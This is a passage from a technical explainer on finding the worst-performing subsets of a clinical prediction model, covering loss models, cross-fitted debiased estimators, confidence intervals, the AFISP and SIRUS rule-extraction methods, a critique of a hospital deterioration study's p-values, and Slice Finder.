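A harmless trait can be more common in the subset than in the full dataset because many members of a failing group happen to have it. Suppose 70% of the patients in group A take a vitamin that has no effect on the model's errors, compared with 20% in each other group. Of the 10,000 patients, 2,200 take it (280 in A and 1,920 in the other groups), which is 22%. The worst 5% consists of all 400 patients in A and 100 from B. Of these, 280 from A and, on average, 20 from B take the vitamin, which is 60% of the subset.

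An evaluator who measured performance separately for patients who do and don't take the vitamin would not notice the mistake. The error rate is 8.6% for those who take it and 4.6% for those who don't, because a larger share of those who take it are in A. The difference disappears when the evaluator compares patients within the same group. In A, for example, the error rate is 40% with or without the vitamin. If everyone started taking it and the four groups stayed the same size, the overall error rate would still be 5.5%.

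The same thing can happen with a characteristic that looks medically important, as in the gap between men and women on chest X-rays that comes from tubes and other support devices. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore describe the characteristics they find as associated with poor performance. An accompanying trait can still be useful if the dataset lacks the features that define the failing group, because it may be the only visible sign of that group. But to predict performance at a hospital where the trait is more common, the evaluator needs to know whether the failing group is more common there too.

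### How extreme the worst case is

The error rate on the worst-performing subset is not a forecast. To reach 36% in the four-group example, group A has to grow from 4% of the patients to 80%, and everyone who hasn't had the test has to disappear. Suppose instead that group A doubles to 8% and the other groups shrink in proportion. Their combined error rate is about 4.1%, so the overall error rate becomes

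0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 4.1% ≈ 6.9%.

This is a rise of 1.4 percentage points. If A alone became more common, the overall error rate would reach 15% when A made up about 30% of the patients.

Some worst-performing subsets describe populations that are unlikely to exist. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) constructs an example with a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the worst-performing 20% of the data, every healthy patient has been tested and no sick patient has. This is the extreme form of the pattern in the sepsis study, where smaller subsets had a weaker correlation between illness and testing. A hospital might well start testing more healthy patients, but it is very unlikely to stop testing sick ones.

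Thams and colleagues conclude that it is often unclear what subset size is plausible, and they propose describing the change directly. In their example, the evaluator multiplies the odds of being tested by one factor for sick patients and another for healthy ones, then looks for the combination of factors, within set limits, that lowers performance most. The result is easier to relate to a realistic change. However, the evaluator has to specify the kind of change beforehand, so this approach is less suited to discovering a failing group that nobody suspected.

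## How is the subset found and its performance estimated?

To select the worst-performing subset, the evaluator has to rank cases by their conditional expected loss, μ(W), but the data contain only one observed loss per case. A misdiagnosed patient has a loss of 1 whether the model errs on 40% of patients with the same features or on 2%. In the four-group example, each group has hundreds of patients, so the evaluator can estimate μ(W) by averaging their losses. Real lists of features are longer. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, so many patients in a dataset of 10,000 will have no exact match to average with.

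Evaluators therefore fit a second model, the loss model, which uses W to predict the first model's loss on a case. It can estimate the error rate for 83-year-old women with diabetes, for example, from other women in their eighties and other patients with diabetes. Li and colleagues fit the loss model by least squares, which minimizes the average squared difference between the predicted and observed losses. The best single prediction for a group of cases is then the group's average loss, so a flexible model with enough data approaches μ(W). When each loss is 0 or 1, the prediction is an estimated probability of error.

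Most regression methods can serve as the loss model. In their sepsis study, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria used kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve. Li and colleagues used boosted decision trees in a simulation. AFISP, a software package for this kind of analysis, defaults to an "explainable boosting" model, which adds up the effects of single features and of selected pairs.

### The procedure step by step

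The procedure of Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria has seven steps when the evaluator holds no variables fixed:

1. Run the model under evaluation on every case and record its loss.
2. Divide the cases at random into K parts of equal size, called folds.
3. Set one fold aside and fit the loss model on all the others.
4. Find the cut-off, η, that a fraction α of the predicted losses in those other folds exceed.
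5. Predict the loss of each case in the fold set aside, and mark the cases above the cut-off.
6. Estimate the worst-case loss from the marked cases, using a formula explained below.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every fold and average the K estimates. The marked cases from all folds together form the worst-performing subset.

The sepsis study used ten folds, which is also the default in AFISP. Each fold in the four-group example then has 1,000 patients, including about 40 from group A and 60 from group B. If α is 5% and the loss model ranks the groups correctly, step 5 marks about 50 patients, all 40 from A and 10 from B. The diagnostic model errs on 18 of these 50 on average, and this number typically varies by chance by three or four in either direction.

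The loss model doesn't depend on α, so the evaluator can fit it once per fold and reuse it for every point on a stability curve, changing only the cut-off.

If the evaluator holds some variables Z fixed, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria estimate a separate cut-off for each value of Z. They use quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile instead of an average.

Step 1 needs a loss for each case, which the AUROC doesn't provide because it compares cases in pairs. The evaluator can instead rank cases by another loss, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and calculate the model's AUROC on the selected cases. AFISP includes several such losses, and some that approximate each case's effect on the AUROC.

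### Why the loss model should not rank its own training cases

A flexible loss model partly memorizes the losses in its training data. In the extreme case, it reproduces every loss, so it ranks patients by observed loss and selects those who were misdiagnosed, whether or not the diagnostic model performs poorly on any group.

Setting a fold aside prevents this. The predicted loss for a patient then depends on that patient's features and on other patients' losses, but not on whether the diagnostic model got this patient right. If the error rate is 5.5% on every kind of patient, the loss model's ranking is noise, and the error rate measured on the marked patients is correctly about 5.5%.

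Cross-fitting rotates the folds so that every case is used to fit the loss model in some rounds and to estimate performance in another. The evaluator could also split the dataset once, but would then use one half only to fit the loss model and the other only to estimate performance.

### What the correction does

The simplest way to estimate the worst-case loss is to put the predicted losses into the tail-average formula, which gives the plug-in estimate. When a fraction α of the cases lies above the cut-off, this equals their average predicted loss. The estimate is often too low because loss models tend to pull extreme predictions towards the average. Many fitting methods do this deliberately, a practice called regularization, to avoid fitting random noise.

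Suppose the loss model predicts error rates of 30% for group A and 16% for group B, when the true rates are 40% and 20%. It still ranks the groups correctly, so it selects the right patients. But the plug-in estimate for the worst 5% is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 16% = 27.2%, well below the true 36%. The correction adds the average difference between the selected patients' observed and predicted losses. This is 10 points for A and 4 for B, or 8.8 points overall, which raises the estimate to 36%.

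In the formula of Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, the estimate for one fold is the average over all its cases of

η̂ + (1/α)(μ̂ − η̂)₊ + (1/α) h (ℓ − μ̂).

The hats denote estimates, ℓ is the observed loss, and h is 1 for a marked case and 0 for any other. The first two terms are the tail-average formula and the third is the correction. For a marked case, the predicted loss μ̂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the expression simplifies to

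η̂ + (1/α) h (ℓ − η̂).

The predicted losses now affect the estimate only by determining which cases are marked. If the marked cases make up exactly a fraction α of the fold, the cut-off cancels too, and the estimate is the average observed loss of the marked cases. If slightly too few cases are marked, the formula counts each missing case as having a loss equal to the cut-off. If too many are marked, it subtracts the cut-off from the total loss once for each surplus case.

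### A dispute over the cut-off

Li and colleagues estimate the same quantity with a slightly different formula:

the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × average of (μ̂ − η)₊ } + (1/α) × average of h(ℓ − μ̂).

The correction is the same, but in the first part they choose a new cut-off in the held-out fold by minimizing the expression in braces. The 2021 estimator keeps the cut-off from the other folds.

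Li and colleagues argue that this difference matters. An estimator is debiased if small errors in the quantities it relies on have no first-order effect on the result. If those errors are ten times smaller, their effect is roughly a hundred times smaller. The 2021 estimator relies on two estimated quantities, the expected losses and the cut-off, so to be debiased it must be insensitive to small errors in both. Li and colleagues say that the 2021 proof of this is wrong and that the estimator does not appear to be debiased.

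Both teams build on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which estimates the average effect of a medical or social programme on the people it helps least. Its formula also contains a minimization, and its argument uses Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivative of a minimum. Li and colleagues point out that the 2021 proof cites this theorem although the 2021 formula doesn't minimize anything.

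We can check directly whether small errors have a first-order effect. Suppose no variables are held fixed, there are no ties, and the dataset is so large that averages equal their expected values.

First, if the predicted losses μ are correct but the cut-off η is slightly wrong, the correction averages zero, which leaves η + (1/α)E[(μ − η)₊]. Raising η by a small amount d increases the first term by d. It also reduces (μ − η)₊ by d for each case above the cut-off. These cases are a fraction α of the total, so after division by α the second term falls by d, and the changes cancel.

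If the cut-off is correct but the predicted losses are wrong by up to d, then in the simplified formula a wrong prediction matters only if it moves a case across the cut-off. Such a case has a true expected loss within d of the cut-off η, so moving it changes its contribution by at most d/α. The share of cases this close to the cut-off is roughly proportional to d, so the total effect is roughly proportional to d² and the first-order effect is also zero here.

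To see the size of these effects, suppose that expected losses are spread evenly between 0 and 40% and α is 10%. The correct cut-off is then 36%, and the true worst-case loss is 38%. The table gives the estimates that result from three kinds of error.

| Size of error | 2021 estimator, cut-off wrong by this much | 2021 estimator, each prediction randomly too high or too low by this much | Plug-in estimate, all predictions too low by this much |
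|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38.125% | 37.875% | 37% |
| 2 points | 38.5% | 37.5% | 36% |

Doubling the error quadruples its effect on the 2021 estimator, but only doubles its effect on the plug-in estimate.

The 2021 estimator is therefore debiased in this setting, even though the cut-off is estimated separately. Li and colleagues are right that Danskin's theorem is the wrong justification, but ordinary differentiation gives the result required at that step of the 2021 proof. The proof is also loose in treating h as if it could vary independently, although μ and η determine it.

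The two formulas also give very similar estimates. With the same loss model and the same cut-off from the other folds, the 2021 estimate is never lower than the other, because the other formula minimizes over η. The gap between the estimates grows with the square of the distance between the two cut-offs. Under the conditions Li and colleagues assume, this gap shrinks faster than the sampling error as the dataset grows.

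*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) independently supports estimating the cut-off separately, because it does so and proves that errors in the cut-off have no first-order effect. It studies the same problem as Jeong and Namkoong, and its estimator has the simplified form above, except that it looks at the lowest values instead of the highest and uses an estimate of each person's treatment effect in place of an observed loss. The paper came before the criticism by Li and colleagues, and it is unclear whether the 2021 team has published a reply.

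This does not validate the whole 2021 proof, which also has to show that the remaining errors shrink fast enough. The first-order effects still cancel when some variables Z are fixed, because a fraction α of the cases lies above the cut-off at every value of Z. But the evaluator then has to estimate the cut-off as a function of Z, and the errors in that function can be much larger than the error in a single number.

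The check also can't show which estimator is more accurate on datasets of ordinary size. Li and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 to 256,000 cases, and their estimates approached the true value as the number of cases grew. However, their notation indicates that they used the plug-in estimate, and they did not test the 2021 estimator.

An evaluator can see whether the choice matters by comparing the share of marked cases with α, which AFISP can plot. If the two match in every fold, both formulas give the average observed loss of the marked cases. A mismatch can arise because a loss model's predictions are often more spread out on its training cases than on new ones, which makes the cut-off too high. Finding the cut-off requires only W, not the correct answers, so Li and colleagues suggest using additional unlabelled cases, which are often cheap to collect.

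### Confidence intervals and small subsets

Even with a perfect ranking, the estimate depends on which cases happen to be in the dataset. To measure this uncertainty, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria calculate the simplified expression for each case, subtract the overall estimate R̂ and average the squares of the results. This average is the variance σ̂². For N cases, the standard error is σ̂/√N and the 95% confidence interval is

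R̂ ± 1.96 σ̂/√N.

The estimator of Li and colleagues has the same variance in large samples.

Small subsets make the interval wider. At α = 5%, each marked case counts 20 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and the other cases add only a constant. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard error is therefore close to that of an ordinary average over αN cases. The following table shows this approximation for the four-group example, assuming the loss model ranks the groups correctly.

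| Subset fraction α | Cases in the subset | Error rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 5.5% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 9% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 16.5% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 500 | 36% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 4.9 |

The 95% interval is about 32% to 40% for the worst 5% and about 30% to 50% for the worst 1%. The full variance formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 2.1 for the worst 5%, because it also allows for chance differences in how many patients from each group enter the dataset.

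The evaluator would need about 46,000 patients to reduce the standard error for the worst 5% to one percentage point. A better formula is unlikely to lower that number. Jeong and Namkoong prove, for treatment effects, that no well-behaved estimator can have a smaller variance than theirs in large samples. They recommend using this limit to plan how many people a study needs if its conclusion has to apply to every subpopulation above a given size.

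The interval is reliable only if the loss model is accurate enough. The 2021 paper and Li and colleagues both require the loss model's largest error to shrink faster than N^(−1/3), so it must more than halve when the dataset becomes eight times larger. Kallus requires only N^(−1/4), a rate at which the error halves when the dataset becomes sixteen times larger. These conditions describe what happens as datasets grow, so an evaluator with a single dataset can't confirm them directly. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria warn that if the loss model improves too slowly, the estimate may still approach the right value while the interval is wrong.

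Li and colleagues also derive upper limits on the estimate's error that apply at any sample size, including when W contains images or text and the loss model is a large neural network. The number of features affects one of these limits only through the loss model's error on new cases, but the limit multiplies that error by 2/α, or 40 for a 5% subset. If losses range from 0 to 1 and the loss model is typically off by 0.025, the limit is 1, the whole range of losses. The limit is guaranteed to hold, but the actual error is usually much smaller.

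### How a loss model can miss rare failures

The correction can't fix a wrong ranking. Suppose the loss model fails to distinguish groups A and B and predicts an error rate of 28% for everyone who had the blood test. Its worst 5% is then a random half of the 1,000 tested patients, and the estimate is 28% instead of the true 36%. At α = 4%, the estimate is also 28%, instead of the true 40%. At α = 10%, the estimate is correct because the subset includes all the tested patients.

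Regularization makes this kind of mistake more likely. A small group with a high error rate resembles random noise, so a fitting method that favours smooth predictions averages the group with its neighbours. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria warn that this can hide high losses in rare kinds of case, and that this is another reason small subsets need large datasets.

The form of the loss model can hide failures too. In the earlier example, where all the errors fell on young men and old women, the error rate was 10% for each sex and each age group. A loss model that only adds an effect of age to an effect of sex would predict 10% for everyone, however much data it had. The default model in AFISP can represent this pattern because it allows interactions between pairs of features, but it could miss a failure that appears only when three features occur together. More flexible models can represent such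 failures, but they need enough cases to tell real failures from chance.

All these ranking errors bias the estimated loss downwards, because a mistaken selection can't, by definition, have a higher expected loss than the true worst-performing subset. Kallus proves the corresponding result for treatment effects and applies it to a study of French job seekers. A publicly run counselling programme raised re-employment within six months by 1.2 percentage points on average compared with a private one, though the difference could have been chance. Even with a simple linear model to rank people, Kallus found, at 90% confidence, that the public programme had a negative average effect on a group containing about 56% of them. Apart from sampling error, a better ranking could only have increased the estimated harm.

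A high loss on the selected subset is therefore evidence of a real weakness, even if the loss model is crude. A flat stability curve is less conclusive, because the loss model may have missed the failing group. Evaluators may benefit from trying several loss models and looking most closely at the one whose selected subset has the highest loss in the held-out folds, though the highest of several estimates is partly due to luck.

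The average loss on the subset is usually more reliable than the ranking of individual cases. Jeong and Namkoong found a similar pattern in a survey of 20,783 Americans, which asked some whether the government spends too much on "welfare" and others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". They used linear models, random forests and boosted trees to estimate how strongly the wording affected different people. Some of these estimates differed by a factor of up to 25 between methods, but the average effects on the worst-case subpopulations were very similar. They expect this stability to break down when α is very small. Similarly, a patient may move in or out of the worst-performing subset when the evaluator changes the loss model, even if the subset's average loss hardly changes.

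### Ties between cases

If W contains only discrete features, such as age group and whether a test was ordered, many cases can have the same predicted loss. The first-order check then fails, because it relies on few cases lying very close to the cut-off. In the four-group example with α = 5%, all 600 patients in group B lie exactly at the cut-off.

Suppose the loss model is right about group A but predicts 22% for group B instead of 20%. If every patient in B counts as above the cut-off, both the 2021 formula and that of Li and colleagues give 34% for the worst 5%. The correct figure is 36%, so overpredicting by two points for group B has lowered the estimate by two points.

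Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria solve this problem by adding tiny random numbers to the predicted losses. The values for group B now differ slightly, so the cut-off falls among them, with about 100 of the group's 600 patients above it. The estimate is then the average observed loss of the right mix of patients, which is 36% on average whether the loss model predicts 20% or 22% for group B. In the sepsis study, the largest number added was 0.00001, far too small to reorder groups whose predicted losses differ noticeably.

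AFISP adds no noise by default, but its documentation recommends adding a small amount when many of the features are discrete. Without this noise, the selected subset can be much larger or smaller than intended. In the example, a strict cut-off would select only the 4% of patients in group A, while one that includes ties would select the 10% in groups A and B.

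## How are the groups inside the subset described?

Once the evaluator has selected the worst-performing subset, it is still only a list of cases. To turn it into named groups, Subbaswamy and colleagues use the second stage of their method, AFISP (Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities). The software package of the same name implements both stages. The second stage has four steps:

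1. Label each case in the evaluation dataset 1 if it is in the subset and 0 if it isn't.
2. Train a classifier to predict this label from the features W, using a kind of classifier that consists of short if-then rules.
3. Treat the condition in each rule, such as "over 65 and tested", as a candidate group.
4. Measure the original model's performance on everyone who meets the condition, inside or outside the subset, and keep the groups that pass a significance test and an effect-size filter.

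The table shows how five possible rules would divide the patients in the four-group example. In that example, the worst 5% consists of group A (over 65 and tested) and 100 patients from group B (65 or under and tested). The last rule uses the harmless vitamin that many patients in group A take.

| Candidate group | Patients | Share of the group in the subset | Share of everyone else in the subset | Error rate |
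|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 and tested | 400 | 100% | 1% | 40% |
| Tested | 1,000 | 50% | 0% | 28% |
| 65 or under and tested | 600 | 17% | 4% | 20% |
| Over 65 | 3,400 | 12% | 2% | 9% |
| Takes the vitamin | 2,200 | 14% | 3% | 9% |

All five conditions are more common inside the subset than outside it, so a classifier could use any of them. The tests in step 4 have to identify the useful descriptions.

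Ties in predicted loss can distort the labels in step 1. In the code published with the package's documentation, AFISP marks every case at or above the cut-off, and the small random numbers for breaking ties don't affect these marks. The "worst 5%" in the example could therefore contain all 1,000 tested patients, and "tested" would describe it perfectly. Evaluators with many yes-or-no features should check the size of the subset before reading the rules.

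### How SIRUS finds stable rules

Many kinds of classifier produce readable rules, but small changes in the data often change the rules a lot. Removing 2% or 3% of the training cases can change a decision tree's structure considerably. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) designed SIRUS to reduce this problem, and Subbaswamy and colleagues chose it for AFISP.

A decision tree sorts cases by one question at a time. The first question might be whether a patient has sepsis, and the next, for those who do, whether they also have anemia. Every point in the tree corresponds to a rule made up of the answers that lead to it. A random forest is a large collection of such trees, each grown on a random sample of the cases, with a random selection of features available at each split. SIRUS keeps the rules that appear in more than a threshold share, p₀, of the trees. A rule that depends on a few unusual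 cases will appear in few trees.

This count works only if different trees can produce exactly the same rule. One tree might split patients at age 64.3 and another at 64.7, which would count as two rules. SIRUS therefore allows splits only at a few fixed values of each numerical feature, usually the nine that divide the cases into ten equal parts. It keeps adding trees until a second run on the same data would produce, on average, 95% of the same rules. This typically takes ten times as many trees as an ordinary random forest.

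SIRUS then removes redundant rules. Bénard and colleagues applied it to 887 passengers of the *Titanic*, 39% of whom survived, and obtained seven rules. One gives a survival rate of 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else. SIRUS averages the rates from all seven rules to predict a passenger's chance of survival. AFISP predicts membership of the worst-performing subset in the same way, but it then uses only the rules' conditions.

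Removing redundant rules makes sense for prediction but can hide a failing group. If the list already contains "sepsis" and "sepsis without anemia", the rule "sepsis with anemia" adds no information, because it covers the patients in the first group but not the second. SIRUS drops it if it appears in fewer trees than the other two, even if the model does worst on patients with both conditions. When a rule on the list contains "without", the patients it excludes are worth checking.

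The rules also have two sides, and the subset may be concentrated on the "else" side. For example, a rule might put 5% of patients with neither anemia nor sepsis in the subset, and 30% of everyone else, meaning patients with anemia, sepsis or both. Here, the code in the documentation lists anemia and sepsis as two separate candidate groups.

Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with six other rule-based methods on 19 public datasets. They trained each method repeatedly on overlapping parts of the same dataset and measured the share of rules that two versions had in common. SIRUS had the best average rank, and its average share ranged from 55% to 87%, depending on the dataset. For a standard decision tree, the average share ranged from 21% to 100%.

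SIRUS has been proven to settle on a fixed list of rules as the dataset grows, but the proof assumes continuous features, and most features in the hospital study are yes-or-no diagnoses. The experiments are more relevant, since SIRUS had 70% to 87% of its rules in common on the four datasets with only categorical features. But the labels in those experiments were fixed, whereas AFISP's labels come from the loss model and can change with the data, so its groups may be less stable than these figures suggest. Repeating both stages on resampled data and counting how often each group comes back would test this directly.

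### The hospital study

In their hospital study, Subbaswamy and colleagues counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died in hospital, was moved unexpectedly to intensive care or had a long stay there. The model they tested uses laboratory tests, vital signs, demographics and the circumstances of admission.

The team built this model to imitate the Advanced Alert Monitor, a system that reduced deaths when 19 hospitals introduced it. The original makes a new prediction every hour, while the imitation makes one from the first data available for each patient. The team notes that its findings don't show where the original system underperforms.

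The data came from adult patients at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network between 2016 and 2021, excluding admissions for labor and delivery. The team set aside a random 20% of the stays at each hospital, 60,998 in total, for evaluation. They trained the model on the remaining stays from only one hospital, because hospitals often use models developed elsewhere.

More than 80 of the 91 features in W were illnesses, and the others were age, sex, the hospital's size and trauma level, and the source, time and season of admission. AUROC fell from 0.986 on all stays (95% confidence interval 0.985 to 0.987) to 0.919 on the worst 5% (0.910 to 0.929), a drop far larger than the uncertainty in either figure. To choose a subset for the second stage, the team trained a baseline model to stand in for an existing one. The baseline's AUROC on the full evaluation dataset was 0.944, and the main model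 scored below this on subsets of about 10% or smaller, so the team used the worst 10%, about 6,100 stays.

SIRUS could combine up to three features. Its threshold p₀ was set to 0.022 by cross-validation, so a rule had to appear in more than 2.2% of the trees. Thirteen groups passed both filters.

| Group | AUROC | 95% interval | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 0.81 | 0.78–0.84 | 562 |
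| Nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) | 0.82 | 0.77–0.86 | 310 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 0.83 | 0.79–0.87 | 306 |
| Sepsis and anemia | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | 606 |
| Acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis | 0.89 | 0.88–0.91 | 1,095 |
| Nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia (listed again) | 0.89 | 0.88–0.91 | 1,468 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 0.89 | 0.88–0.91 | 1,137 |
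| Sepsis | 0.91 | 0.90–0.93 | 1,361 |
| Hypoxemia | 0.91 | 0.90–0.93 | 1,587 |
| Nonspecific lung disease and not admitted from the emergency department | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 | 468 |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 0.92 | 0.90–0.95 | 422 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility and admitted from the emergency department | 0.93 | 0.91–0.94 | 2,196 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 0.93 | 0.92–0.94 | 3,035 |

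The published table gives the same definition for two groups, one with 310 patients and the other with 1,468, so at least one definition must be wrong. The groups also overlap heavily. Eight of the 13 involve either nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, so the table doesn't describe 13 separate failures.

### Why most of the groups need two features

Nine of the 13 groups combine two features, and none combines three. For some of the nine, the second feature makes a large difference to how accurately the model ranks patients. For example, the model ranks sepsis patients less accurately when they also have anemia or acute respiratory failure, but a figure for sepsis alone mixes them with other sepsis patients.

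The worst group is the clearest case. Neither anemia nor nonspecific lung disease appears in the table by itself, so an evaluator who looked only at single features might have missed all 562 of these patients.

For other groups, the second feature adds little. Almost all patients with acute respiratory failure (1,095 of 1,137) have no bronchitis, so excluding patients with bronchitis barely changes the group. The AUROC is 0.93 both for all patients from nursing facilities and for the subset of them admitted through the emergency department. These two groups are defined by two features because the combinations helped SIRUS predict who was in the worst-performing subset, and the later filters don't test whether each feature is necessary.

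### How well the rules match the subset

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the SIRUS classifier on stays it had not been trained on. It distinguished members of the worst 10% from other patients with an AUROC of 0.895. When they set it to flag 80% of the members, it left 86.3% of the other patients unflagged.

The paper describes the classifier as accurate, but patients outside the subset outnumber those in it nine to one. In a dataset of 60,998 stays, the classifier would flag about 4,900 members and about 7,500 non-members, so about 60% of the flagged stays would be outside the subset.

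These mistakes come mainly from keeping the rules few and short, not from missing information. The loss model selected the subset using the same 91 features, so a sufficiently complex classifier could reproduce that selection almost exactly. The figures describe the SIRUS rules together, not the 13 groups that remained after filtering.

### What the p-values can support

The study uses the bootstrap to test whether each group's AUROC is below 0.944. For a group of 422 patients, this means drawing 422 at random from the group, allowing repeats, and calculating the sample's AUROC. The team did this 100 times for each group. The spread of the 100 results estimates how much the AUROC would vary by chance in new samples of the same size.

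The group with nonspecific lung disease and no infection has an AUROC of 0.92, with an interval from 0.90 to 0.95. This interval implies a standard error of about 0.013, so the AUROC is about 1.9 standard errors below 0.944. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this low if the true AUROC were 0.944, is about 0.03. But the study reports p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups, even after correcting for the number of tests.

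The likely explanation is that the test treated the 100 resampled AUROCs as 100 independent measurements. The standard error of their average would then be a tenth of 0.013, which would put the group about 19 standard errors below the threshold. But the samples aren't independent, because they all come from the same 422 patients. Using 10,000 resamples would make the result look ten times stronger without adding any patients.

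This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, but the interval alone casts doubt on the p-value. Its upper end is above the threshold of 0.944, so if the interval covers the middle 95% of the resamples, more than 2.5% of them reached the threshold.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence is for each group. Nine of the 13 groups are more than four standard errors below 0.944. The other four, which have AUROCs of 0.92 or 0.93, are between about 1.8 and 2.7 standard errors below it. The study used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more candidate groups. About two of these four would pass if there were only 13 candidates, and none would if there were 50, the package's default maximum number of rules. These counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

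The published code doesn't show how the study calculated its p-values, because it uses a different test. In the version shown in the documentation, AFISP runs a t-test that compares the average loss of patients inside the group with that of everyone else. A disabled line refers to bootstrapped AUROCs and a performance threshold, which suggests an earlier version followed the paper. The t-test correctly bases its standard error on the number of patients. However, it doesn't use the 0.944 threshold, so a group can pass because its loss is higher than average even if its AUROC is acceptable. Users of later releases, such as AFISP 0.2.1 from July 2026, may want to check which test their version runs.

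A more basic problem with both tests is that they are run on the same patients used to find the groups. Suppose the model makes unusually many errors by chance on patients admitted in spring. Most folds will show this excess, so the loss model will predict higher losses for spring patients, and SIRUS may produce a rule about them. The test will then find the same chance excess. Cross-fitting prevents a patient's own loss from determining whether that patient enters the subset, but it doesn't make the final test independent.

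The Holm–Bonferroni correction covers only the rules that are tested, not the much larger number of groups the procedure could have proposed. Dividing the usual significance level of 0.05 by the 34,716 possible groups with one or two features gives a stricter standard of about 0.0000014, or 4.7 standard errors. The seven groups with AUROCs of 0.89 or less would meet it. This standard is still slightly too lenient because the search also allowed groups with three features.

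The p-values therefore can't establish that all 13 groups fall below the threshold, but there is still good evidence that the model does worse on the lowest groups. Their AUROCs may be somewhat too low, since the procedure favors groups on which the model happened to do badly in this dataset. To get unbiased figures, an evaluator could find the groups in one half of the data and measure performance on them in the other half. The package's developers describe AFISP as a tool for exploratory analysis that should prompt further investigation, and the 13 groups suit that purpose.

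### The effect-size filter

In a large dataset, even a small difference can be statistically significant. In the four-group example, the difference in error rate between people who do and don't take the harmless vitamin is about six standard errors, so the vitamin would pass the package's t-test. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore also require the effect size described earlier (Cohen's d) to be at least 0.4 when they compare a group with everyone else. They took this filter from earlier methods that search for failing groups directly.

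The paper calculates the averages from the expected losses that the loss model predicts. The documented version of AFISP uses observed losses and a cut-off of 0.3. The choice of losses matters because expected losses vary much less from patient to patient than observed losses do. The following table gives both versions of d for the example, assuming that the loss model is correct and that the paper also calculates the standard deviation from expected losses.

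| Candidate group | d from observed losses | d from expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 and tested | 1.66 | 8.5 |
| Tested | 1.16 | 7.4 |
| 65 or under and tested | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| Over 65 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Takes the vitamin | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The vitamin passes the paper's filter but not the package's, even though the package has the lower cut-off. Observed losses give the better result here, but neither version checks whether a trait is harmless, so a vitamin taken by almost everyone in group A and almost no one else would pass both filters.

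### Why a curve can fall when no short rule fits

The loss model can rank cases using all the features, but each rule can use only two or three. A stability curve can therefore fall steeply even when every short rule describes a group on which the model does fairly well.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 40% on patients with at least seven of eight chronic conditions, and 2% on everyone else. If each condition independently affects half of the patients, this group makes up 9 in every 256 patients, or 3.5%.

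| Group | Share of patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 3.3% |
| Has one particular condition | 50% | 4.4% |
| Has two particular conditions | 25% | 6.2% |
| Has three particular conditions | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| Has at least seven of the eight | 3.5% | 40% |

A loss model that adds up the effects of the eight conditions would rank the failing group highest, so the stability curve would rise from an error rate of 3.3% to 40%. But the best three-condition rule describes a group with an error rate of only 9.1%. An exact description would need eight rules, each with seven conditions.

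The SIRUS classifier could still identify the subset perfectly by averaging eight rules, one for each condition. Its score would rise with the number of conditions a patient has, so the failing group would score highest. But each rule alone describes half of all patients, a group with an error rate of 4.4%. The whole classifier's accuracy, such as the AUROC of 0.895 in the hospital study, is therefore weak evidence that its individual rules describe failing groups well.

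When the curve falls but the rules describe only groups with mild problems, the evaluator can try adding features that summarize several others. In this example, adding the number of chronic conditions to W would let a single rule, "seven or more conditions", describe the failing group exactly.

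## Does searching every possible group find more?

If a dataset has named features, an evaluator can skip the worst-performing subset and test groups directly. A program lists combinations of feature values, called slices, such as "sepsis and anemia", and measures the model's loss on each one. On the hospital model, such a search flagged 748 slices, while AFISP found 13 groups, but many of the 748 contain mostly the same patients.

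The number of slices grows quickly with the number of features. With d yes-or-no features, there are 2d slices defined by one feature and 2d² defined by one or two.

| Yes-or-no features | Slices with one feature | With up to two | With up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 1,160 |
| 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 19,650 |
| 250 | 500 | 125,000 | 20.7 million |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 million | 167 billion |

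The search on the hospital model covered 34,716 slices, each defined by at most two features. That equals 263 single values plus their 34,453 possible pairs, so the 91 features apparently had 263 values in total. Allowing three features, as AFISP did, would have added about 3 million slices.

### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, the program that searched the hospital data. It starts with slices defined by a single feature and adds one feature at a time. For each slice, it compares the average loss with that of all other cases, and reports the slice if the difference passes both an effect-size threshold and a significance test. It puts slices with fewer features first and, among slices with the same number of features, those with more cases first. It stops once it has found as many slices as the user requested.

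Testing so many slices can cause false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and 34,716 tests of a model with no failing groups would produce about 1,700. Slice Finder limits false alarms with alpha-investing, where alpha is the significance level, not the subset fraction. The program has a limited allowance of error probability. Tests use it up, and each significant result restores some of it. The program tests the most promising slices first because their significant results leave more of the allowance for later tests.

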